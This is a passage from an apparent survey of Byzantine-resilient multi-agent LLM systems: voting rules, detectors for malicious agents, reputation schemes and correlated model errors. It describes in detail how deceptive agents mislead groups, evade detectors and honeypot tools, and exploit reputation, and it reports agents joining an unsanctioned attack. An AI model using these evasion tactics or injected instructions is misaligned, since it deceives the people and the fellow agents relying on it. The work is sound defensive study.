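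A test with a 2026 frontier model shows the same limit. Four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversaries worked on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition. SAC reached a round-level accuracy of 93.3 per cent and CP-WBFT 10 per cent. But all four honest agents had solved every problem before they communicated, so a majority vote at the start would have scored 100 per cent. The adversaries made up more than a third of the group, which withstood them because each honest agent could solve the problems alone.

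The adversary was also weak. In a further test with 30 mathematics problems and four strong agents, Lee and colleagues replaced the two weak honest agents with adversaries. In fully connected groups, round-level accuracy rose from 83.3 to 93.3 per cent under SAC and from 33.3 to 60.0 per cent under CP-WBFT. Part of the rise may be chance because there were so few problems, but a serious attacker should do more damage than a weak model that is trying to help. The adversaries answered a different question, which made their answers easy to reject, and never wrote a plausible wrong solution to the actual problem.

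### Learning weights from past agreement

An aggregator can also weight agents by their record instead of by their confidence. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for questions with K fixed options. If agent i is right with probability x_i, its vote should count

w_i = ln[(K − 1) · x_i / (1 − x_i)].

With two options, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the better agent outvotes five of the weaker ones. An agent that guesses at random has a weight of zero. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on average if the agents' errors are independent given the correct answer.

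Measuring x_i requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues avoid this by looking at how often agents agree with one another. They start from the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than agents would expect from their own answers. It can correct a crowd that shares a common misconception. Ai and colleagues prove that among independent agents that do no worse than chance, it gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. They therefore invert it. For each agent i, their rule calculates how likely i would be to give answer s if each other agent j had answered differently from how it did:

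S(s, i) = average over j ≠ i and over all a ≠ a_j of P(A_i = s | A_j = a),

where a_j is the answer j actually gave. The group chooses the s with the most votes after subtracting the sum of S(s, i) over all agents. Nobody asks the agents what they expect. The program estimates the probabilities from their answers to many other questions.

In an example from the paper, agents 1 and 2 always answer yes/no questions correctly, while agents 3 and 4 guess. On one question, agents 1 and 2 say yes and agents 3 and 4 say no, so the vote is tied. In the past, agents 1 and 2 have always agreed, and every other pair has agreed half the time.

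- If agent 2 had said no, agent 1 would certainly not have said yes. Agents 3 and 4 reveal nothing about agent 1, so each contributes ½. Agent 1's expected vote for yes is (0 + ½ + ½)/3 = ⅓, and agent 2's is the same.
- The expected vote of agents 3 and 4 for yes is ½ each.

The expected total for "yes" is 5/3 and the actual total is 2, so "yes" exceeds its expected total by 1/3. "No" falls short by the same amount, so "yes" wins. Across all possible cases, this rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 7 times in 8, and the surprisingly popular rule is right 3 times in 4.

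The gains on real data are smaller. With four models answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, majority voting scored 89.3 per cent, the inverted rule 90.0 per cent, and weights estimated from past agreement 90.4 per cent. The best single model scored 91.0 per cent, but identifying it would require an answer key. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority voting scored 17.2 per cent and the estimated weights 24.8 per cent.

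None of these tests included an adversary, and the method is most vulnerable to collusion. If agents 3 and 4 in the example still guess, but base their guesses on the same coin flip, they always agree with each other, as agents 1 and 2 do. The record of past agreement is then the same for both pairs, and the rule returns a tie. With a third colluder, the colluders would win. Ai and colleagues extended their theory to some forms of dependence and found gains with eight models from four families, but no statistic based only on agreement can distinguish two well-informed agents from two that copy each other. Checking answers against a key would expose the guessers, but not an agent that answers honestly until an important question comes up and then lies.

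### When nobody can check the answer

Most of these tests used questions that a capable scorer can solve, and Ai and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work. The XSTest experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to testing judgement. They prompt the agents to say how sure they are that they should answer the question, so the agents' confidence measures whether answering is appropriate. When the agents could communicate only through a weaker model at the centre of the network, agent accuracy under the prompt version fell from 17.1 to 4.3 per cent.

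In the checkout case, an evaluator that sees only the seven sentences can't find out what happened. Expired certificates do stop payments, so X's explanation contradicts no known fact, fits the context and is logically sound. It could score highly on all of DecentLLMs' criteria except the one for invention, which the evaluator can't detect without the server's records. An evaluator that could read the logs or replay the traffic could test the explanation, and the scores for style and plausibility would matter much less.

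Adding evaluators does not protect the result if they all find the same false answer convincing, because a geometric median then reproduces their shared error. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, warn that judge models often share training data, designs and prompts, and that methods which treat their verdicts as independent can assign high confidence to wrong answers. An attacker can also deliberately try to persuade the evaluators. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, report that an insider trained to persuade other agents remained effective against existing Byzantine-resilience defences.

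## Can malicious agents be identified and excluded?

The methods described so far limit the damage that a bad answer does in one round. In SAC, the protocol by Lee and colleagues, each agent drops its lowest-scoring neighbours, but those neighbours take part again in the next round. Expelling a malicious agent would stop it from trying again, but it requires better evidence, because a group that expels an agent by mistake loses all of that agent's later contributions instead of a single answer.

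### What signatures can prove

Classical protocols can prove that some participants lied. In the signed broadcast protocol, for example, two contradictory orders signed by C prove that C equivocated. Nobody can forge such a proof against an honest participant without that participant's signing key. An honest participant can still produce this evidence against itself by accident, for example if its operator restores an old backup and the program votes a second time.

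Signatures can also identify culprits after a protocol has failed. If two certificates from the same step conflict, every participant in both quorums signed both. With n = 3f + 1, this identifies at least f + 1 culprits, or four out of ten participants. Conflicting certificates from different views are harder to judge, because an honest replica may have had a good reason to change its vote. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether the culprits can be identified then depends on small details of what the replicas sign and store.

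PeerReview, which Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel introduced in 2007, covers other kinds of misbehaviour. Each participant logs its messages in a form that reveals any later changes. Other participants replay the log through a correct copy of the program, and any difference in the output proves a fault. A participant that refuses to hand over its log only comes under suspicion, because a slow network could cause the same delay.

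Replaying an agent's computation to detect misbehavior requires a deterministic program. An honest agent whose language model samples its words may give a different answer on replay, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the agent is malicious. Deterministic inference solves this problem if the agent's owner discloses the model, prompt and seed. Even then, a matching replay shows only that the agent ran the promised model on the promised input.

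A misleading paragraph usually breaks no rule that a program could check. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, designed four attacks of this kind. In the checkout case, X could carry them out as follows:

- It keeps recommending an hourly restart of the database because this is "the safe option", although withdrawing the release would be better.
- It steers the discussion from the cause of the failure to a related question, such as how to speed up payments.
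- It cites an industry standard that does not exist.
- It asks for one more check after another until the discussion has used up its time and budget.

A cautious or confused honest agent could send any of these messages. Only the third contains a plainly false statement, and honest models invent facts too. X's signature proves that X wrote the message, but not that X meant to deceive.

Brito and Baquero tested an authentication check in a system whose agents pass their models' internal state to a coordinator. The check accepted all 774 unaltered transmissions and rejected all 295 that had been tampered with in transit. However, it does not protect against an agent that produces a malicious state and authenticates it properly.

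### Anomalies in the message graph

Most detectors for language-model agents therefore look for statistical signs of an attack. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a conversation as a graph, with agents as nodes and links that carry messages. After each round, the program takes four steps.

1. It computes embeddings of what each agent has written and of the messages on each link.
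2. A graph neural network repeatedly combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours and links.
3. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is an attacker.
4. The program cuts the outgoing links of the suspects, so that other agents no longer receive their messages.

The network learns from simulated conversations in which the researchers know who the attackers are. Some attackers are prompted to spread false information, some have false entries in their memory, and others receive malicious text from a tool.

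Wang and colleagues tested a detector meant to recognise attackers in groups of AI agents. In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents answering commonsense questions, 29 per cent were wrong or malicious at the start. After three rounds, the share was 46 per cent without the detector and 27.5 per cent with it. A detector trained on groups of eight also worked in a group of 65, where it reduced the share from 51 to 12 per cent. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced tool attacks, more agents misbehaved with the detector than without it in all four types of network. They also report that the detector recognised attackers in role-playing groups with an accuracy of over 80 per cent, but this figure does not show how many honest agents it accused.

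The detector works much less well on types of attack it wasn't trained on. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained it on malicious prompts and tested it on false memories. It ranked a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest agent only 60 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with at least 94 per cent for the types of attack it was trained on.

BlindGuard learns from normal conversations only. To imitate attackers, it adds random noise to the embeddings of some honest agents and trains a network to separate these from the rest. It then gives agent i the suspicion score

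s(i) = −(1/N) · Σ sim(z_i, z_j), summed over all N agents j,

where z_i is the vector the network computes for agent i and sim is the cosine similarity. The less an agent resembles the others, the more suspicious it is. On the false memories, BlindGuard ranked the attacker higher 73 to 79 per cent of the time. It was weakest on mathematics in three of the four networks, perhaps because a wrong solution can share nearly all its words with a right one.

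*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a detector that summarises the theme of the conversation and flags agents whose messages stray from it.

Both methods measure how unusual an agent is, so they share the weakness of geometric filters. An honest agent with special evidence can get a high score, and a liar that stays close to the majority's wording gets a low one.

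*SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes a language-model overseer that applies security policies to single agents, single messages and whole chains of messages. Checking chains could expose colluders whose messages look harmless one at a time. But the group has to trust the overseer, and attackers can try to deceive it because it reads their messages too.

### Culprits and victims

An honest agent that believes a liar starts to spread the lie itself. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, call such agents infected, meaning that they were right at first and went wrong during the discussion. When the defence stopped only the original attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11 per cent higher for memory attacks and 30 per cent higher for tool attacks than when it also treated infected agents.

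INFA-Guard estimates separately whether each agent is an attacker and whether it is infected. It uses a language model to correct the infected agents' replies, and it replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious. This keeps the group at full size, but if that agent is a well-disguised attacker, it gains a second vote.

The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o mini agents that were wrong or malicious after three rounds in tests by Zhou and colleagues. AgentXposed, the detector from *Who's the Mole?*, either removes suspects or reminds them of their proper role.

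| Attack | No defence | AgentXposed, removing | AgentXposed, reminding | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, commonsense | 59.3 | 49.0 | 55.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Prompt, mathematics | 18.0 | 35.7 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Tool | 67.5 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Memory | 38.3 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

On mathematics, removing suspects almost doubled the share of bad answers. Wrongful removals may explain part of this, but reminding suspects of their role also worsened the results, so the questioning may confuse agents. With the larger model Qwen3-235B, removal made almost no difference on the same task. The developers of a rival method ran the comparison, and AgentXposed was built for subtler attacks than the ones they tested.

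INFA-Guard also judges agents partly by their neighbours. Zhou and colleagues prove that every infected agent has a malicious or infected neighbour, but the proof assumes that honest agents go wrong only through their neighbours. Language models also change correct answers without outside influence. When the program finds an infected agent with no malicious or infected neighbour, it may clear that agent or relabel its neighbours as malicious or infected. An attacker could exploit this rule by starting with a correct answer and then drifting to a wrong one. It would look like an infected agent, and the program could mislabel the honest agents around it.

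*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the damage without removing any agents. The program records every agent's messages, memory and tool results in each round. A trained inspector model follows suspicious links through this record, and a diagnosis step decides which states are harmful. A harmful state counts as a source if no other harmful state precedes it. The program cleans the source, for instance by deleting a false memory, and reruns everything that depended on it. In a chain of agents answering commonsense questions, this reduced the share of bad agents from 52 to 16 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent for the best competing method.

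The method suits a company that runs all the agents itself, because using it requires access to their memories and the ability to rerun them. It can also identify the wrong agent. If X only hints that a certificate has expired and A says so openly, the method may classify X's message as harmless and identify A as the source.

### Reputation over many tasks

A single conversation gives little evidence about an agent, so a system can keep a score over many tasks. SentinelNet (Feng and Pan, 2025) uses credits for this purpose. A simple score is (r + 1)/(t + 2), where r is the number of correct answers in t tasks. It starts at one half and approaches the agent's true accuracy.

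Such a score works against agents that are bad all the time, but it helps an agent that behaves well until a decision matters. After 98 correct answers in 98 tasks, its score is 0.99. If it then lies about the decision the attacker cares about, its score falls only to 0.98, and it still ranks far above an honest agent with an accuracy of 85 per cent. Counting only the last ten tasks would make the score fall further after a lie, but the liar could restore a perfect score with ten honest answers. Weighting important tasks more heavily helps only after the first important lie is detected.

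The score also depends on someone finding out which answers were correct. If it measures agreement with the majority instead, colluders can raise one another's scores and lower those of honest dissenters.

### Questions with known answers

An operator can obtain reliable marks by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. The shop could give its agents the logs of past failures with established causes. If a share q of all tasks are tests and an agent lies on a random share p of tasks, the probability that at least one lie falls on a test within T tasks is

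1 − (1 − qp)^T.

If one task in twenty is a test, an agent that always lies has a 95 per cent chance of lying on a test within 60 tasks. For an agent that lies on a tenth of its tasks, the chance is 26 per cent. An agent that lies only once has a 5 per cent chance of doing so on a test, or no chance if it can recognise the tests. Tests based on old failures with published explanations would be easy to recognise.

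One wrong answer cannot justify expelling an agent, because honest agents make mistakes. For the next table, we assume that the shop removes any agent that gives five or more wrong answers in twenty independent tests.

| Agent | Wrong answers on average | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and honest | 10% | 4% |
| Weak but honest | 25% | 59% |
| Lies half the time | 50% | 99% |
| Lies only on real, important tasks | 10% | 4% |

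The rule removes most weak honest agents and keeps the patient attacker. Removing weak agents may be sensible as quality control, but it provides little security. The group also loses agents that might have recovered during the discussion.

AgentXposed tries to detect malicious agents by questioning agents about themselves. Its questionnaires draw on HEXACO, a six-trait model of human personality, and on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. Xie and colleagues report that HEXACO detected malicious agents better than two other personality models. But an attacker can prepare its agent for such questions. Critics also blame the Reid technique for false confessions, which are a serious concern with language models because these models often go along with what a questioner suggests.

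Traps can provide clearer evidence of a malicious agent than questionnaires. *AgentShield* (2026) gives agents fake tools that no legitimate task requires, so calling one suggests that an attacker has hijacked the agent. The defence was tested against 48 attacks designed to avoid detection. Some of the simulated attackers knew only that a defence existed, some knew the names of the fake tools, and some knew the whole defence. Each attack was run three times on each of four models in each of three languages, for a total of 1,728 runs.

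All 43 attacks that succeeded against commercial models were detected. These were all attacks on GPT-4o mini, because GPT-5 mini refused every attack. With only 43 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent. Across all models, agents called fake tools 87 times even though the attack included a warning that the tool was a trap.

The traps work because the attacker has to act through a model that does not follow instructions reliably. An attacker that runs its own agent could block the fake tools with one line of code. The traps also do not catch an agent that writes misleading text without calling a forbidden tool.

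### How many accusations are right?

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of Byzantine agents and falsely accuses 5 per cent of honest ones. The share of its accusations that are correct also depends on how common Byzantine agents are. If b is their share of the group, the share of correct accusations is

0.8b / (0.8b + 0.05(1 − b)).

| Byzantine agents | Correct accusations on average | False accusations on average | Share correct |
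|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 14% |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

Published tests usually plant attackers in every group and so resemble the first row. Miao and colleagues put exactly three attackers in each system and had every detector name the three most suspicious agents, so each missed attacker meant a false accusation against an honest agent. In a group without attackers, the same rule would always accuse three honest agents.

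Repeated checks make false accusations more likely if one alarm is enough for removal. Over 20 independent checks, an honest agent has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring three alarms in five checks catches 94 per cent of Byzantine agents and accuses about 0.1 per cent of honest ones, which raises the share of correct accusations in the third row from 14 to 89 per cent. But this calculation also assumes independent errors. A detector that flags an honest agent for its unusual style or special evidence will probably do so in every check.

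### What a wrong removal does to the bound

The table starts with ten agents, three of them Byzantine. This is the most that a group of ten can tolerate under the classical bound, and a group of nine can tolerate only two.

| Removed | Agents left | Byzantine agents left | Byzantine agents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 honest | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 Byzantine | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 Byzantine, 2 honest | 7 | 2 | 2 |
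| 1 Byzantine, 3 honest | 6 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, no quorum size works. Two quorums of six out of nine may share only the three Byzantine agents, so the group could reach two conflicting decisions. A quorum of seven needs at least one Byzantine agent to cooperate, so the group may never decide.

A group of 3f + 1 agents, f of them Byzantine, stays within the bound as long as it removes at most two honest agents for every Byzantine one, so at least a third of all removals must be correct. With a trusted aggregator and only 2f + 1 agents, at least half must be correct. An attacker that cannot break the bound directly may be able to break it by getting one honest agent expelled.

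A large group with few attackers can withstand more mistaken exclusions. If one of 100 agents is Byzantine, removing five honest ones leaves a group that still tolerates 31 Byzantine agents. But the group may lose information that no other agent has. When Brito and Baquero removed an essential specialist from groups whose members held different evidence, 10 of 21 correct answers changed.

The remaining agents must also agree on who has been removed. If some count ten members and others count nine, they may use different quorum sizes. A group without a trusted component therefore has to put each removal through its consensus protocol. Every honest agent will accept two contradictory messages signed by the same agent as proof of misbehavior, but suspicion scores may differ from one agent to the next.

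### Lowering an agent's weight

A group can reduce a suspect's weight instead of expelling it. Zheng and colleagues weight agents by confidence, and other systems weight them by past performance. Wrongly suspecting an honest agent then does less harm and is easier to reverse. If ten agents have equal weight and three are Byzantine, the Byzantine share is 30 per cent. Expelling one honest agent raises it to a third, which breaks the bound, while halving that agent's weight raises it only to 31.6 per cent.

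Small mistakes still add up, since halving the weights of two honest agents affects the bound as much as expelling one. An attacker whose weight is reduced also keeps part of its vote, and if weights can recover, it can behave well until it regains the rest.

Reducing the weight of a suspect agent's vote does not stop it from persuading other agents. If they still read its messages, it can convince agents whose votes count in full. To prevent this, the group can stop forwarding the suspect's messages while continuing to collect its answers. It can reinstate the agent if those answers prove correct, but this only works for tasks where someone eventually learns the correct answer.

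## How many agents are likely to fail together?

A protocol for ten participants can tolerate three Byzantine ones, but it can't prevent a fourth from failing. The designer has to choose f, the number of faulty agents to tolerate, by estimating how often agents fail and how often they fail at the same time. A vote on answers can go wrong when too many agents give the same wrong answer, whether or not anyone attacked them. Language-model agents often share a model or much of their training data, and they read one another's messages, so their failures are rarely independent.

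### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose seven agents answer a yes/no question and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least four of them are wrong is

35(0.1)⁴(0.9)³ + 21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ = 0.0027,

or 0.27 per cent. Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from a cause that affects all seven, such as a false statement in their training data. On 5 per cent of questions, all seven are then wrong and the vote cannot help. On the remaining questions, a wrong majority almost never occurs. The group is therefore wrong about 5 per cent of the time, although each agent is as accurate as before.

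| Number of agents | Wrong result, independent errors | Wrong result, half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.0% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 5.0% |

Adding agents removes independent errors but not shared ones. The designer also cannot choose f from the average error rate alone. An average of 0.7 of the seven agents are wrong whether their errors are all independent or half shared. But when half of the error is shared, f = 2 is enough on about 95 per cent of questions, and on most of the others all seven agents are wrong, so even f = 6 would be too small.

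### Why a wrong answer is not a crash

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) rely on errors being independent to make cheap models dependable. Their system, developed at the company Lyzr, divides a task into small steps and runs each step five times, on several different models. It groups the outputs by their embeddings and takes an answer from the largest group. If that group contains less than 60 per cent of the outputs, the system draws more, up to thirteen. Patel and colleagues claim that the system makes 3.4 errors per million steps, the "Six Sigma" standard in manufacturing, when it uses models that are wrong 5 per cent of the time.

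They treat a model's error as a crash fault because models do not try to defeat the vote. But a crashed participant sends nothing, so if four of five agents crash and the fifth is right, the aggregator receives only the correct answer. If three of the five instead make the same mistake and send the same wrong answer, that answer wins, even though none of the agents is malicious.

Patel and colleagues are right that 2f + 1 agents are enough, but the reason is that a trusted aggregator counts the votes. The designer still has to know f. Their own formula for correlated errors shows how much depends on it. If p is the error rate of one agent, P the group's error rate when errors are independent, and ρ the correlation between the agents' errors, the group's error rate is at most

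(1 − ρ)P + ρp.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. With p = 0.05, the formula's second term alone is 0.004, so the formula allows 4,000 errors per million steps, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. This is an upper limit, and the real rate could be lower. They nevertheless conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Their formula for the largest tolerable correlation gives 1 − ρ instead of ρ. With thirteen agents, the correct value is about 0.00005.

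The claim also requires wrong answers to differ from one another. Even with independent errors, at least four of the first five outputs are wrong on about 30 steps per million. If those wrong outputs match, they pass the 60 per cent threshold immediately, so the system never draws the additional outputs that might have corrected them. Patel and colleagues assume that wrong answers are diverse, and they acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all agents share. Confirming their error rate by experiment would take about 880,000 steps without an error. They do not give the number of steps with their main results.

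### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a voter picks the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on the same million random inputs.

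Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs more than one program failed, about ten times as many inputs as expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The dependence between two programs could be strong. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together on an average of 0.3 inputs per million. A failure here means that at least one of 241 results was wrong, so both programs may still have reached the right launch decision on those inputs.

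The students could make the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

A majority vote of all 27 programs would still have been right on every input, since at most eight failed together. Knight and Leveson conclude only that theory that assumes independent failures may overstate reliability, and caution that they studied a single application. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misstated what they had done.

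### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

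More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A designer who picks the most accurate models for a committee therefore tends to pick models that make the same mistakes. Models with different names can also be wrong in nearly identical ways. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

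*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more recent test of fifteen models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, together they are worth

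k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label, so they could have signed a valid certificate for it with any quorum size. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the most common answer among 100 people, and the test deliberately includes items on which people disagreed.

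Forecasts show even stronger dependence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, three forecasts this correlated are worth 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

### How far does mixing models help?

A mixed committee often does worse than its best member. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in the same group.

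| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 30 models and tested them on questions from MMLU-Pro. The vote was more accurate than the best member in only 10 per cent of groups. This comparison favours the best member, because Kim picked it using the answers to the same questions. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19 per cent of groups. In every group, other members correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, but voting does not identify which member is right.

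A committee may be worth having even if it is slightly less accurate than its best member, because an attacker who hijacks a model working alone controls every answer. But the protection is weaker if the same attack works on all its members.

Using models from different suppliers gives a committee only some of the diversity it needs. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. These differences are small compared with the average agreement rates of 60 and 42 per cent.

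Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose models that are less likely to fail together. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, which indicates how many patterns they share, after correcting for how often each character occurs. On ten separate benchmarks, a score for shared failure (0 means no more than chance) fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. The compression measure helps rank pairs on average, but it predicts little about any one pair, and even the least similar models failed together more often than chance.

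*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view and reports that errors in mixed committees are independent enough for voting to work in practice. Whether they are independent enough depends on the target. Its theorem that a growing committee's accuracy approaches 100 per cent assumes fully independent errors. With correlated errors, accuracy stops improving at some point, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves for a simple model of correlation. If each language model has accuracy α, the error rate of an unlimited committee is

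Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ measures how much the models' errors depend on a common factor. For models that are right 90 per cent of the time, this is about 0.5 per cent if ρ is 0.25 and 3.5 per cent if ρ is 0.5. Either could be a worthwhile improvement on 10 per cent, but neither comes close to 3.4 per million.

Giving agents different evidence may prevent more shared failures than giving them different models. In the checkout case, an agent that replays the traffic and an agent that reads the server's log can go wrong in different ways, even if they run the same model. Seven different models that see the same misleading chart may all blame the new release.

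To choose f, a designer can give the group questions with known answers and count how often more than f agents get the same question wrong. Multiplying the agents' separate error rates would miss the errors they share. If more than f agents never fail together in 3,000 independent tests, the true rate of such failures is probably below 0.1 per cent. That estimate applies only to questions like those in the test, and an attacker can look for other kinds.

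### Faults that spread through messages

Agents can also fail together because one of them writes something that the others read. A Byzantine replica in PBFT can send false votes, but those votes cannot change how an honest replica is programmed. A language model receives its instructions and other agents' messages as one text, so a message from one agent can change how another behaves.

A message can make an agent fail in two ways. It can persuade the agent, which then follows the protocol but votes for a false answer. Or it can contain an instruction, such as "sign whatever X proposes". An agent that obeys no longer follows the protocol and becomes Byzantine. Both can make the group agree on something false, but a successful instruction can also destroy agreement.

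For example, a group of ten that tolerates three Byzantine agents may start with only one, which sends an instruction to the other nine. If each of the nine has a 10 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others, more than three agents end up Byzantine about 5 per cent of the time. This rises to 26 per cent of the time if the chance of obeying is 20 per cent, and to 54 per cent if it is 30 per cent. Agents that share a model may all obey or all refuse, in which case a 10 per cent chance of obeying gives a 10 per cent chance that all ten become Byzantine.

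Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured how much lying agents can affect the final answer in a "mixture of agents". Three models write first, three others read their texts and write new ones, and a final model reads only the second set and gives the answer. In the main test, the final model had to answer multiple-choice questions about a story it could not see. The researchers gave honest agents the story and the correct answer. They gave each liar a wrong answer and told it to argue for that answer and against the correct one.

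| Lying agents | Final model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| One, in the second layer | 87.8% |
| Three, all in the second layer | 64.2% |
| Three, all in the first layer | 23.2% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that lies spread. The final model read only texts by the three honest agents in the second layer, which had the story and the correct answer, yet it chose the liars' answer on about 70 per cent of questions. Without any help, it was right 46 per cent of the time. Conversely, liars in the second layer were less effective when they had first read honest texts.

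One liar could do much more damage if nobody could check its claims. In the worst case Wolf and colleagues found, they gave each agent a different part of the story and changed the final model, and a single liar reduced accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 per cent. In a test with open-ended questions, a judge model preferred the group's answers to GPT-4's 49.2 per cent of the time. A single liar reduced this to 37.9 per cent, about what the final model achieved alone.

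They also tried a filter that sorts the second layer's texts into two groups by their embeddings and removes the smaller group. In the worst case, this raised accuracy from 44 to 82 per cent. But they tested the filter with only one liar among three agents. Two liars with similar texts would form the larger group, and the filter would remove the honest agent's text.

Wang and colleagues found that lies can spread in ordinary discussions too, when they ran groups without their detector. One precaution is to collect and count all answers before any agent reads another's, although the agents then can't correct honest mistakes through discussion. Another is to let agents exchange only choices from a fixed list, because a choice such as "database" or "new release" can't contain a persuasive argument or a hidden instruction.

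Agents can also adopt the same course of action without voting on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### One operator with many identities

A company that runs all its own agents knows how many there are. In an open network, where anyone can join, one operator can register many agents under different names, which is called a Sybil attack. The attacker can add Byzantine agents until there are more than the protocol can tolerate, without corrupting any honest ones.

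With ten honest agents, five fake ones exceed the classical bound, because a group of fifteen tolerates only four. If a trusted aggregator counts the votes, ten fake agents can force a tie and eleven can win. Signatures do not prevent this, since they prove which key signed a message but not how many keys one person holds. The attacker may not need much computing power, because one model can write the answers for all the fake agents.

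A network can prevent the attack by admitting only agents from a list of known organisations and giving each organisation one vote. Open blockchains instead tie votes to computing work or to money that participants deposit, so an attacker needs a large share of the total work or money, however many names it uses. But neither method makes the honest participants' judgements independent. If ten companies each have a vote and all run the same model, a single mistake by that model can make all ten votes wrong.
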